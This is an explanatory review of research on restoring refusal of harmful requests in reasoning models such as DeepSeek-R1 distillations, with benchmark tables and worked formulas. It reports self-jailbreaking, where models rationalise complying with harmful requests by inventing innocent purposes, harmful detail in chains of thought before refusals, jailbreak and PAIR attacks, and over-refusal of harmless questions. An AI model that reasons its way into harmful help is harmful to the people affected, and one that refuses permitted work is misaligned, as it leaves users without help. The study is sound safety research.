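# Improving refusal of harmful requests in large reasoning models without capability loss

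## What is a reasoning model, and what counts as refusing a harmful request?

A large reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before its answer. In this intermediate text, the model works through the problem by trying approaches, checking steps and sometimes starting again. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 are the best-known early examples. Such models do much better than ordinary chat models at mathematics, programming and science, but the training that gives them this skill often makes them comply with harmful requests they would have refused before it. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to restore refusal without weakening the models' reasoning.

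### Two parts of an output, and harm in either

*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) notes that a reasoning model has nearly the same structure as a chat model. The difference is in the training. Users can get an ordinary chat model to write a short chain of thought by adding "Let's think step by step" to a question, but a reasoning model writes one without being asked. In one of the survey's examples, the question is how many blue golf balls a juggler has if half of the juggler's 16 balls are golf balls and half of the golf balls are blue. In the chain of thought, the model works out that there are 8 golf balls and that half of 8 is 4, and then it answers 4.

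Both kinds of model write one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and each new token depends on all the text before it. The chain of thought comes before the answer, so it affects the answer. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe a format in which the model puts its reasoning between an opening and a closing marker and its answer after them. DeepSeek-R1 wrote more tokens for harder problems, with fewer than 100 for a sum like 1+1 and an average of 8,793 on mathematics competition problems from 2024.

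Harmful material can appear before or after the closing marker. *Chain of Risk* (2026) documents three patterns: harmful material in both parts, harmful material in the reasoning followed by a refusal, and reasoning that looks fairly harmless followed by a harmful answer. The second pattern is easy to miss. In an example from *TRACE* (2026), the model Qwen3-8B responded to a request about evading drug tests by setting out detailed strategies in its chain of thought and then refusing.

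*SafeChain* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measured how common each pattern is by scoring the reasoning and the answer separately in outputs from the DeepSeek-R1 family. On StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests from *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024), both parts were safe in 41.1% of cases and both were harmful in 34.8%. Only the reasoning was harmful in 22.4%, and only the answer in 1.7%. Scoring just the answers therefore gives a rate of 36.5% harmful outputs, while counting harm in either part gives 58.9%. On WildJailbreak, a set of disguised requests, the gap was smaller, with rates of 43% and 51%.

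Whether harmful reasoning matters in practice depends largely on who can read it. OpenAI does not show users the chain of thought of its o-series models, but DeepSeek-R1 displays its own, and anyone who runs an open model on their own computer can read all of its reasoning.

### Refusals and jailbreaks

A model refuses a harmful request when it declines to give the harmful help the user asked for, whether or not it offers a safe alternative. For example, if a user asks for an email that would trick people into revealing their bank details, a model that declines to write it has refused, even if it also explains how to recognise such emails.

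*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes full refusal, full compliance and partial refusal, where a model does some of both. In its tests, one model declined to discuss "killing time" at an airport because it might be harmful, then listed ways to pass the time there. Partial refusal is more serious when the request is harmful, since an answer can open with an apology and still give the help.

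A model can give a harmless answer and still fail the user through over-refusal, which means refusing a harmless request, usually one that resembles a harmful one. *The Ai2 Safety Toolkit* (Dziri, 2024) gives the example of a programmer who asks how to "kill a Python process", that is, to stop a running program, and a model that declines because it will not assist violence.

A jailbreak is an input built to make a model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse, for example by presenting the request as background material for a video game. DeepSeek's team added jailbreak text to the questions in its own safety test. The share of unsafe answers rose from 25.2% to 85.9% for DeepSeek-R1 without any outside filter, and from 9.0% to 12.1% for o1, though o1's results include the effect of any filters OpenAI runs around the model.

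### How training changes what a model writes

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine which token it is likely to write next. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. To teach refusal, a researcher might use examples in which a user asks for help with fraud, the chain of thought identifies the fraud, and the answer declines. The researcher would then adjust the parameters until the model tends to write similar reasoning and refusals.

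Reinforcement learning needs no model answer. The model produces several answers of its own, a scoring rule or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. DeepSeek sampled 16 outputs for each question and compared each score with the rest of the group:

advantage = (score − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers to a mathematics question are right and score 1, while the other 12 score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. Safety has no answer key like the one for mathematics, so DeepSeek trained a separate model to score it, using 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe.

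Distillation means training a smaller model to imitate the outputs of a larger one. DeepSeek fine-tuned six smaller models on about 800,000 samples, of which about 600,000 were reasoning problems with worked solutions.

### Judges

A judge is the model or rule that decides whether an answer counts as harmful. The crudest kind searches for stock phrases such as "I cannot". Llama-Guard, a classifier from Meta, labels a response safe or unsafe. Jiang and colleagues tested both methods on 272 responses that people had also labelled, and found that Llama-Guard agreed with the human labels 88.2% of the time, compared with 70.2% for phrase matching.

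The StrongREJECT judge is more graded. A language model decides whether the answer refused (1 for yes, 0 for no) and rates from 1 to 5 how specific and how convincing it was. Souly and colleagues rescale the two ratings to run from 0 to 1 and combine them:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) ÷ 2

An answer that does not refuse, is fully specific (1) and is moderately convincing (0.5) scores 0.75. Refusals and empty rambling score 0. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reprints the judge's instructions, which include a rule to give the higher rating when in doubt.

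Most studies report a single number, either the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful test requests that get a harmful answer, or the safety rate, which is the share that get a safe one. If the prompts and the judge are the same, the two rates add up to 100%.

### What the standard tests contain

Benchmark designers have based their categories of harm largely on AI companies' usage policies. StrongREJECT has six: violence, sexual content, hateful or discriminatory material, disinformation, nonviolent crime, and trade in illegal goods or services. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) also has categories for computer intrusion, for chemical and biological weapons and drugs, and for copyright violations. *STAR-1* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2025), a set of safety training examples, includes self-harm and privacy among its eight categories.

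| Test | What it contains | Number of items |
|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT | Direct harmful requests | 313, with a short version of 60 |
| HarmBench | Harmful behaviours to elicit from a model | 510 (400 text only, 110 with an image) |
| AdvBench | Harmful requests written by a language model | 520 |
| WildJailbreak | Harmful and harmless requests, both plain and in the style of jailbreaks | About 262,000 for training; 2,000 harmful and 250 harmless for testing |
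| XSTest | Harmless questions that look harmful, with unsafe counterparts | 250 harmless, 200 unsafe |
| AIME 2024 | Problems from a US high-school mathematics competition | 30 |
| MATH-500 | Mathematics problems | 500 |
| GPQA Diamond | Doctoral-level questions in physics, chemistry and biology | 198 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming competition problems | Varies with the dates chosen |

The harm tests are not interchangeable. AdvBench is repetitive, and Souly and colleagues found that 24 of its 520 prompts ask for bomb-making instructions. They took about a tenth of their own set from AdvBench, but kept only requests that were distinct, answerable and refused by the major companies' latest models. In HarmBench, 100 of the 510 behaviours concern copyright, which can lower a model's score for reasons that have little to do with danger. DeepSeek's team attributed much of DeepSeek-R1's poor result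 on HarmBench to requests such as one for the lyrics of a well-known song.

WildJailbreak contains both a training set and a test set, which matters when interpreting a study that uses both. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), which introduced it, describes four kinds of prompt, because a model trained only on harmful ones may learn to refuse anything that resembles them. Later studies often test on a sample. Jiang and colleagues drew 250 jailbreak prompts at random, and the STAR-1 team also used 250.

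XSTest checks for over-refusal directly. Its harmless questions use alarming words in innocent senses ("What's the best way to gut a fish?") or ask about topics such as fictional characters and historical events. Röttger and colleagues also included unsafe counterparts to these questions, because otherwise a model that complied with everything would get a perfect score.

### The models that most open studies use

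DeepSeek released its distilled models in January 2025, in sizes of 1.5, 7, 8, 14, 32 and 70 billion parameters. It built them on existing open models from the Qwen and Llama families. Most open research on restoring refusal uses the sizes up to 32 billion, because anyone can download these models and retrain them with modest computing power. Wang and colleagues needed 45 minutes on eight graphics cards to fine-tune the 8-billion-parameter model on their 1,000 examples. The range of sizes also allows comparisons within one family, and the markers make it easy to separate the reasoning from the answer.

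The distilled DeepSeek-R1 models often fail to refuse harmful requests, which leaves room for improvement. DeepSeek trained them with supervised fine-tuning alone, whereas the full DeepSeek-R1 also had a final stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded safe responses. On StrongREJECT, Jiang and colleagues measured a safety rate of 19.2% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, 50.5% for the 32-billion-parameter model and 84.7% for the full DeepSeek-R1.

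Even these starting scores vary between evaluations. The STAR-1 team measured 74.1% for the 32-billion-parameter model on StrongREJECT, which differs from the other team's score although both used Llama-Guard and took the model's single most likely output. Their WildJailbreak scores are close (57.2% and 58.4%). One possible explanation is that only one team's judge scored the chain of thought, which would affect StrongREJECT more because safe answers after harmful reasoning are much more common there.

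By late 2026 the distilled models are nearly two years old, and they are far smaller than the leading models. The full DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, is about 21 times the size of the 32-billion-parameter version. Some more recent work uses newer models, but these are often still small. *TRACE*, for example, uses Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. Success on a 7-billion-parameter model from January 2025 does not establish that a method will work on a leading model, though it may well do so.

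### Reading a results table

Suppose that a team applies two training methods to the 7-billion distilled model and reports the following. The figures are invented.

| Model | Harm: harmful answers on StrongREJECT | Over-refusal: harmless XSTest questions refused | Reasoning: correct answers on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 60.1% | 4.0% | 50.0% |
| After method A | 10.2% | 8.0% | 46.7% |
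| After method B | 1.0% | 34.0% | 36.7% |

The harm column shows the attack success rate, so lower is better. Method A reduces harmful answers from 188 to 32 out of 313. This is an absolute reduction of about 50 percentage points and a relative reduction of 83%. A paper that reports safety rates would show the same change as a rise from 39.9% to 89.8%.

Method B is clearly better on harm alone, with only 3 harmful answers left. But it refuses 85 of the 250 harmless questions, while the original model refused 10. Röttger and colleagues point out that a model that refuses every prompt would be perfectly harmless but completely useless.

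In the reasoning column, higher is better, and a drop caused by safety training is called the safety tax. Each AIME question is worth 3.3 points, so the model got one fewer question right after method A, a difference that might easily disappear in a second run. It got four fewer right after method B, which looks more like real damage, but with 30 questions chance could still explain a good part of the drop. On MATH-500, where each question is worth 0.2 points, a drop of the same size would be hard to attribute to chance. If the judge scored only the final answers, the 1.0% in the harm column doesn't show how often the model wrote harmful material before refusing.

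## Why does reasoning training weaken refusal, and why can restoring refusal weaken reasoning?

Developers of reasoning models often start with an instruct model, which already follows instructions and refuses many harmful requests, then teach it to reason at length, and finally train it on safety. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured refusal and reasoning at each stage of a simplified version of this sequence. Reasoning training made the model far more likely to answer harmful requests, and the safety training that reversed this made it worse at reasoning.

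### An experiment with two losses

The instruct model was Qwen-32B-instruct. The reasoning model was s1.1-32B, which other researchers had made by fine-tuning Qwen-32B-instruct on worked reasoning problems. Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned s1.1-32B separately on two sets of 1,000 examples, with five passes through each set. One set, DirectRefusal, pairs every harmful question with the same thought, "I should not answer this question!", and a short refusal. The other came from SafeChain, a dataset in which the model reasons at length about the request before it refuses.

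To measure harm, they asked each model 1,000 unseen questions from the BeaverTails dataset and used a moderation model from the same project to judge the answers.

| Model | Harmful answers | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH-500 | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct model | 16.7% | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 40.8% |
| After reasoning training | 60.4% | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% |
| Then DirectRefusal | 0.8% | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% |
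| Then SafeChain | 30.8% | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but it erased the accuracy gained from reasoning training and left the model worse than the instruct model on all three reasoning tests. SafeChain preserved most of the gain in reasoning and halved the harmful answers, though the model still gave them at nearly twice the instruct model's rate.

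DirectRefusal cut the number of correct answers on MATH-500 from 458 to 244, a drop far too large to be chance. The evidence that SafeChain harms reasoning is weaker. Its average score fell by 7.1 points, but the average gives the 30 AIME problems the same weight as the 500 in MATH-500, so three AIME problems account for nearly half of the drop. The loss of 21 correct answers on MATH-500 is better evidence of a real decline.

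The researchers also defined harm broadly. Their example of a harmful question asks for "the f word" in Spanish, so a harm rate of 60.4% doesn't mean that the model gave dangerous help in 60% of cases.

Huang and colleagues use "safety tax" as a name for the trade-off in general. As a number, it is the positive part of the drop in performance:

safety tax = max(0, performance before safety training − performance after)

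On average accuracy, the tax was 30.9 points for DirectRefusal and 7.1 for SafeChain. The tax is zero if accuracy rises after safety training, so computing it for each test and then averaging slightly overstates it. Suppose safety training has no real effect, but chance moves each score up or down by 3 points. Half of the tests will then show a tax of 3 points and half a tax of 0, so the average will be 1.5 points when it should be 0.

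Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment on two more 32-billion-parameter reasoning models, DeepSeek's distilled model and LIMO, using GPQA as the only reasoning test.

| Model | Harmful answers: before | DirectRefusal | SafeChain | GPQA: before | DirectRefusal | SafeChain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 60.4% | 0.8% | 30.8% | 58.6% | 35.4% | 51.5% |
| DeepSeek distilled 32B | 50.7% | 6.3% | 42.1% | 55.6% | 40.4% | 54.5% |
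| LIMO 32B | 29.5% | 1.2% | 30.5% | 49.5% | 34.8% | 41.4% |

DirectRefusal made all three models much safer but lowered their accuracy by about 15 to 23 points. SafeChain's effects varied more. DeepSeek's model answered only two fewer of the 198 questions correctly, perhaps because a larger DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain examples and their style was familiar, but its rate of harmful answers fell by only 8.6 points. LIMO lost 8.1 points of accuracy without becoming any safer, so safety and reasoning do not trade off at a fixed rate.

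### How a model reasons its way past a refusal

Fine-tuning an ordinary chat model on harmless data can weaken its refusals. The usual explanation is forgetting, in which training changes the parameters that refusal depended on and nothing in the new data restores them. By contrast, Yong and Bach (2026) argue in *Self-Jailbreaking* that reasoning models can still recognize a harmful request but generate reasoning that justifies answering it.

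In one example, a user asks for a strategy to steal credit card information from a shop's customers. The model s1.1-7B writes in its chain of thought that this is a serious crime. It then raises the possibility that the user is a security professional testing the shop's defences, though nothing in the request suggested this, and provides a plan. In other cases, models assumed that the question was hypothetical, that the answer might do some good, or that the act might be legal where the user lived.

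Yong and Bach tested nine open reasoning models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Developers had trained them on mathematics, science, puzzles or code, with no attempt to make them harmful. On StrongREJECT, fewer than 5% of the original models' answers were harmful, compared with 60% to 95% of the reasoning models' answers.

Those levels are probably somewhat too high. The judge, GPT-5, rated each answer from 1 to 5, and Yong and Bach counted everything above 1 as harmful, including mostly unhelpful answers that contained one useful detail. They also fixed the chain of thought at 500 tokens, which is short for these models. But the judge's strictness could hardly account for a gap of 55 points or more.

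Yong and Bach also used GPT-5 to search the chains of thought for sentences rationalising compliance. When checked against 250 hand-labelled examples, GPT-5 identified chains containing such sentences with 94% precision and 93% recall. Across the nine models, between 20% and 60% of the harmful answers came after at least one of these sentences. Self-jailbreaking is therefore common, but it leaves many of the failures unexplained, as Yong and Bach acknowledge.

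In more than 85% of the self-jailbreaking cases, the chain of thought correctly described the request as harmful or illegal, which is fairly direct evidence that the models comply despite recognizing the harm. Yong and Bach also asked three families of reasoning models to classify the StrongREJECT requests as safe or unsafe, and the models were right 95% to 99% of the time. This result is less convincing than it looks, because every request in StrongREJECT is harmful, so a model that labelled everything unsafe would score 100%.

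The habit does not seem to come from imitation. Yong and Bach searched the 1,000 training examples for s1.1 and found none of the typical phrases, such as "maybe the user" or "hypothetical". To see what had changed, they looked at activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. They gave the original Qwen model opposing instructions, such as to always help or to always decline, and used the difference between the resulting activations as a direction representing compliance. They found a direction for perceived harmfulness in a similar way.

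After s1.1-7B had read a harmful request, but before it began to reason, its activations were already much further towards compliance than the original model's. One plausible reason is that its training examples are all questions followed by persistent attempts to answer them, which may teach a model to answer whatever it is asked.

The chain of thought adds to this effect. In 102 hand-labelled cases, Yong and Bach measured the activations before and after a self-jailbreaking sentence. They then went back to the same point and had the model write a different sentence that did not rationalise anything.

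| Next sentence in the chain of thought | Change in compliance | Change in perceived harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Self-jailbreaking sentence | +3.1 | −2.9 |
| Replacement sentence | −0.2 | +0.1 |

The sentence must account for the difference, since everything before it was identical. Pushing the activations back towards perceived harmfulness made the model refuse more often, which suggests the shift also affects the final answer. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) examines a related fall in refusal signals inside reasoning models.

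Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Outthink Their Safety*, reached a similar diagnosis by a different method. They divided each chain of thought into three stages: noticing the risk, analysing it, and choosing how to respond. They then gave 2,000 WildJailbreak prompts to reasoning models, used Llama-Guard to find the harmful answers, and used another language model to check whether the first stage had identified the danger. It had done so in nearly 80% of the harmful cases overall, and in 93.7% of those from the full DeepSeek-R1.

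These shares are well above the 20% to 60% that Yong and Bach report, but the two teams count different things. Mao and colleagues include any case in which the model identifies a risk but still gives a harmful answer. In 57% to 59% of these cases, the model reasoned that a warning would be enough. In another 37% to 41%, it reinterpreted the request as innocent, which is closer to what Yong and Bach count. Multiplying this second group's share by the overall shares gives about 30% to 38% of all harmful answers, which is within Yong and Bach's range. The two sets of findings therefore do not conflict, though the comparison is rough because the prompts and most of the models differ.

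The fix depends on whether the model fails to notice harm or notices it and answers anyway. In the first case, the model needs to learn what harm looks like. In the second, more examples of harmful requests may not help much, and training has to change what the model does after it notices the harm.

### Does the training route matter?

The models in these studies were trained to reason in different ways, some of which may weaken refusal less than others. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning and instruct models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters across three training routes: fine-tuning on reasoning examples, reinforcement learning, and distillation from a stronger model. The first and third routes are similar, since DeepSeek's distillation was itself supervised fine-tuning.

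The audit covers six areas, including toxic language, stereotyping, privacy and moral judgement. For refusal of harmful requests, however, it compares only the distilled models with their instruct counterparts. The distilled models had a safety rate of 20%, against 80% for the instruct models. This comparison doesn't show whether distillation is better or worse than the other two routes.

The other areas give some indirect evidence. Kini and colleagues asked models to continue passages that tend to draw out offensive text, and scored the results for toxicity from 0 to 100. They conclude that fine-tuning does the most damage, with an average score of 41.9, compared with 31.4 for reinforcement learning, 20.3 for distillation and 17.7 for the instruct models. But the instruct average covers all five models, while each training route includes only some of the sizes. When each reasoning model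 is compared with its own instruct counterpart, reinforcement learning has the largest average increase, at 21.7 points, followed by fine-tuning at 18.0 and distillation at 0.3. When the instructions explicitly forbade toxic text, the same comparison gives fine-tuning the largest increase, at 22.2 points against 14.1 for reinforcement learning.

The clearest comparison is at 1.5 billion parameters, where all three routes have the same instruct model as their baseline.

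| 1.5-billion-parameter model | Toxicity score | MATH-500 | Drift on moral questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct model | 11.9 | 49.8% | – |
| Fine-tuning (s1.1) | 40.4 | 42.4% | 409.6 |
| Reinforcement learning (DeepScaleR) | 23.6 | 87.2% | 19.3 |
| Distillation (DeepSeek) | 23.3 | 82.8% | 26.6 |

The last column shows how far each model's behaviour has moved from that of the instruct model. Kini and colleagues sampled answers y to a prompt x from the reasoning model and calculated the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

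drift = average of log [ P(y given x) ÷ Q(y given x) ]

Here P is the probability the reasoning model assigns to an answer, and Q is the probability the instruct model assigns to it. If the two models behave identically, the drift is zero. Drift tends to be higher for long answers because small differences add up over many tokens.

At this size, fine-tuning did worst, causing the most drift without even improving the model's mathematics. The similar toxicity scores of the other two models are less informative because DeepScaleR's developers built it by applying reinforcement learning to DeepSeek's distilled model. Kini and colleagues describe their drift measure as a diagnostic rather than evidence of a cause, and they did not calculate it for harmful requests.

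Reasoning training can also make models refuse harmless questions. The instruct models refused 0.5% of harmless moral questions, while the reasoning models refused 82.7% after fine-tuning, 32.0% after distillation and 15.8% after reinforcement learning. Some of these may be failures to follow the required answer format rather than real refusals, since the smallest fine-tuned model refused every question when the prompt had no examples and none when it had five.

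*Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) presents the case that reinforcement learning does less harm. It studies training that rewards a model only for verifiably correct answers and penalizes it for moving too far from the original model. The paper reports that this training improved reasoning while maintaining or improving safety on five sets of harmful requests. The comparison includes s1.1-32B and another fine-tuned model built on the same instruct model as the paper's own 32-billion-parameter version.

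They also offer a mathematical argument. Suppose that a model can follow several lines of reasoning r in response to a prompt, and that line r leads to a correct answer with probability g(r). The best policy under this kind of training multiplies the original probability of each line by a weight:

new probability of r ∝ old probability of r × exp(g(r) ÷ β)

The number β sets the strength of the penalty. If s(r) is the probability that line r gives a safe answer, and w(r) is the weight exp(g(r) ÷ β), then the change in safety is:

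change in safety = covariance of s and w ÷ average of w

Safety falls only if the lines of reasoning that earn more reward also tend to be less safe. For example, a model might start out equally likely to follow either of two lines. One is correct 90% of the time and safe 50% of the time, and the other is correct 50% of the time and safe 90% of the time. With β = 0.4, training raises the probability of the first line from 50% to about 73%, so overall safety drops from 70% to about 61%. If both lines were equally safe, overall safety would not change.

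Cho and colleagues conclude that training preserves safety when success and safety are statistically independent. The conclusion follows, but the argument treats each prompt separately. A harmful request earns no reward in mathematics training, so the formula predicts no change in how the model responds to it. Real models use the same parameters for every prompt, so training on mathematics can change their answers to other questions. The theory leaves out this spillover, which is what needs explaining.

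Cho and colleagues' experiments are therefore more persuasive than the theory, but they must be weighed against Yong and Bach's. Two of Yong and Bach's nine models were listed as trained to reason with reinforcement learning, and both gave harmful answers to at least 60% of requests. One had already been distilled, which could account for the damage. The other, UniReason-Qwen3-14B-RL, is stronger evidence that reinforcement learning can weaken refusal. Cho and colleagues trained their own models on grade-school mathematics and stopped early, so lighter training might explain their better result. Reinforcement learning can apparently preserve refusal under some conditions, but it doesn't always do so.

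### Why refusal training can damage reasoning, and whether it must

Huang and colleagues write that there "seems to be an unavoidable trade-off" between reasoning and safety. Their experiment shows a trade-off for their training recipe, and the results on three models make it unlikely that the s1.1-32B result was a fluke. But the experiment cannot show that the trade-off is unavoidable, because that is a claim about every possible way of training a model, and a single method that restores refusal without weakening reasoning would refute it.

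The recipe is also rather harsh, because in the safety stage the model saw only harmful questions and refusals, with no mathematics to maintain its other skills. DirectRefusal used the same six-word thought in all 1,000 examples, and the model was trained on them five times. A model could easily learn from this to think briefly about everything. Huang and colleagues did not report how long their models reasoned about mathematics after safety training, but Mao and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on STAR-1, the set of 1,000 safety examples, wrote substantially shorter responses to AIME and GPQA problems. The 32-billion-parameter version also checked its work less often, about 2.1 times per AIME problem instead of 2.5.

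Shorter reasoning is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The parameter changes that teach refusal may also directly conflict with those that support reasoning. Huang and colleagues note that their results might not apply to reinforcement learning, and *Beyond SFT* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning preserves reasoning better.

Yong and Bach tried a much lighter intervention than adding a safety stage at the end of training. They mixed 50 examples from STAR-1 into the 1,000 reasoning examples for s1.1-7B and retrained it from the original Qwen model. Harmful answers on StrongREJECT fell from 80.2% to 4.9%, with no loss of accuracy on MATH-500 or GPQA. The same approach reduced the rate from 81.7% to 8.1% for a Llama model.

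This result, achieved with so little data, suggests that restoring refusal need not cause a large loss of reasoning ability. Yong and Bach used fewer safety examples, longer reasoning, a smaller model and a single mixed training stage, and any of these differences could explain why reasoning suffered less than in Huang and colleagues' experiments. Protection was weaker against disguised requests. On WildJailbreak, 19.7% of the Qwen-based model's answers were still harmful, down from 90.7%.

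After the 50 examples, about 37% of the model's safe outputs still contained some self-jailbreaking, but the model went on to refuse. Its activations had moved back away from compliance, so a brief mention of an innocent purpose in its reasoning was no longer enough to change the answer.

Mao and colleagues tried to correct the faulty reasoning more directly with a method called Chain-of-Guardrail. A classifier checks the model's own response to a harmful request for self-jailbreaking and identifies its type. The model then repairs the response in one of two ways. In Safety Recomposition, it keeps the part that identifies the risk and rewrites the analysis and plan that follow. In Safety Backtrack, it keeps the whole chain of thought and adds a passage that identifies and corrects the mistake. The researchers then fine-tune the model on the repaired responses.

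Safety Backtrack's training examples still contain the bad reasoning, so Mao and colleagues exclude that part from the training objective. The model then learns to write the correction but not the mistake. Without this exclusion, harmful answers on WildJailbreak rose from 8.0% to 22.4% for the 8-billion-parameter model.

They compared both versions with earlier methods on Qwen3 models of 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The results for the largest are averages over five tests of harm and four of reasoning:

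| Qwen3-32B | Harmful answers | Reasoning accuracy | Safety tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 39.8% | 85.8% | – |
| SafeChain | 38.8% | 77.2% | 8.6 points |
| STAR-1 | 14.9% | 77.0% | 8.8 points |
| Safety Backtrack | 9.9% | 83.6% | 2.2 points |
| Safety Recomposition | 6.1% | 84.9% | 0.9 points |

On the two smaller models, both versions lowered accuracy by 0.3 to 1.4 points. SafeChain also lowered accuracy and barely improved safety, as it had for LIMO.

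Mao and colleagues attribute their success to correcting only the steps that go wrong. That may be right, but their comparison does not separate the effect of this from two other differences. They built their training data from a pool of 15,000 harmful requests, compared with 1,000 examples in STAR-1, and the model wrote its own repairs, so the text was already close to its normal style. A fairer test would give the other methods the same requests and let the model write those examples too. The main comparisons by Mao and colleagues and by Yong and Bach also omit harmless requests that look harmful, so they could have missed an increase in over-refusal.

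## How much does fine-tuning on examples of safe reasoning achieve?

Most attempts to restore refusal involve fine-tuning the reasoning model on examples of safe reasoning. A thousand examples and about an hour of training can cut harmful answers to direct requests from more than half to a few per cent. Training the model to refuse disguised requests is harder, and success depends heavily on what reasoning the examples contain.

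### How to build the examples

Jiang and colleagues built the first dataset of safe reasoning, SafeChain, which has 40,000 examples. The method has changed little since. Researchers collect prompts, have a strong reasoning model write a chain of thought and an answer for each, filter the results, and fine-tune the target model on what remains. STAR-1 illustrates these steps in detail.

Wang and colleagues started with 529,816 harmful requests from 18 sources. People wrote some, language models wrote others, and the rest came from inserting requests into fixed templates. Many were nearly identical, so the team compared their wording and meaning and removed the duplicates, which left 40,961.

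The team then wrote eight policies, one for each category of harm, based on the usage rules of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. Each policy states its aim and how to respond to different kinds of request. GPT-4o sorted the requests into the categories, and DeepSeek-R1 received each request with the relevant policy and wrote a chain of thought and an answer. The team left the policy out of the finished examples, so a model trained on them has to learn to recall the rules itself. Wang and colleagues took this idea from deliberative alignment, an OpenAI method that also involves reinforcement learning.

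GPT-4o scored every example on three criteria: whether the reasoning and answer were safe, whether they applied only the relevant rules, and whether the reasoning was coherent and matched the answer. Only 2,368 examples, fewer than 6%, scored 10 on all three. To get down to 1,000 without letting one source or category dominate, the team repeatedly removed the example with the highest discard score:

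discard score = share of examples from the same source × share from the same category

An example scores zero unless its source and its category both have at least an average share of the remaining examples. Suppose that 30% of those examples come from one source and 25% concern crime. A crime example from that source scores 0.30 × 0.25 = 0.075 and is removed early, while an example from the same source in a rare category scores 0 and stays.

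Fine-tuning takes five passes through the 1,000 examples in batches of 128, so the safety training consists of only about 40 parameter updates.

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used a simpler version of this method in *RealSafe-R1*. When they gave DeepSeek-R1 written policies, its reasoning sometimes avoided the restrictions by assigning a request to a less restrictive category. They therefore chose clearly unacceptable requests, instructed DeepSeek-R1 to refuse once it identified an obvious risk, and discarded responses without an explicit refusal. This produced 15,000 examples, a third of them with jailbreak prompts.

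On the distilled 32-billion-parameter model, RealSafe-R1 training lowered the StrongREJECT score from 0.25 to 0.00 for direct requests. Under PAIR, an automated attack in which another language model repeatedly rewrites a request based on the target's replies, the score fell from 0.73 to 0.27. Across five model sizes, changes in average performance in mathematics, science and programming ranged from −2.0 to +1.2 points. But the training set contained no harmless requests, and over-refusal rose sharply.

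### More examples, or better ones?

Wang and colleagues compared STAR-1 with SafeChain on the two smallest distilled models. They also tried 1,000 examples from their own pipeline that GPT-4o had scored lower. The safety rates are averages over four tests, and the reasoning scores over five.

| Training data | 1.5B: safety rate | 1.5B: reasoning | 7B: safety rate | 7B: reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
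| None | 35.8% | 44.2% | 45.4% | 60.4% |
| SafeChain, random 1,000 | 66.1% | 41.3% | 67.1% | 60.6% |
| SafeChain, all 40,000 | 71.3% | 40.0% | 70.6% | 59.7% |
| Lower-scoring 1,000 | 76.0% | 41.6% | 83.9% | 57.7% |
| STAR-1 | 90.3% | 43.0% | 93.3% | 57.4% |

Using forty times as much SafeChain data raised the safety rate by only 5.2 and 3.5 points. Choosing high-scoring examples over lower-scoring ones raised it by 14.3 and 9.4 points. The two sets of examples came from the same pipeline and were the same size, so this is good evidence for strict filtering.

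The gap between STAR-1 and SafeChain is harder to interpret. Every request in STAR-1 is harmful, but SafeChain includes harmless ones, so a thousand SafeChain examples contain fewer refusals than a thousand from STAR-1. Fine-tuning on STAR-1 also lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's reasoning score by 3.0 points, compared with 0.7 for the full SafeChain dataset, although the smaller model reasoned better after STAR-1 than after SafeChain.

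SafeChain's filter may be part of the problem. *ThinkSafe* (Lee, Park et al., 2026) describes it as sampling five responses to each prompt and keeping the prompt only if all five are safe. If each response is safe with probability α, the prompt is kept with probability α⁵, which is 59% when α is 0.9 and 3% when α is 0.5. The remaining prompts are mostly ones that DeepSeek-R1 already handled well, so they teach little about difficult cases.

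Other teams have also found SafeChain weak. *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) trained five distilled models on all 40,000 examples. The rate of harmful answers fell by only 9 to 12 percentage points, from starting rates of 70% to 84%. Lee and colleagues found that SafeChain training raised Qwen3-8B's rate of harmful answers on StrongREJECT from 4.5% to 39.0%. The training examples came from DeepSeek-R1, and imitating it may have overwritten Qwen3's more cautious behavior.

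### Does the reasoning have to be there?

Wang and colleagues next removed the chains of thought from STAR-1 and kept only the refusals. They trained both reasoning models and ordinary instruct models on each version. The table gives average safety rates.

| Model | Before | STAR-1 | STAR-1 without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled 1.5B | 35.8% | 90.3% | 54.1% |
| Distilled 7B | 45.4% | 93.3% | 79.2% |
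| Distilled 8B | 55.7% | 94.6% | 89.5% |
| Qwen instruct 1.5B | 81.6% | 94.1% | 94.9% |
| Qwen instruct 7B | 80.7% | 93.8% | 97.5% |
| Llama instruct 8B | 85.0% | 91.4% | 97.7% |

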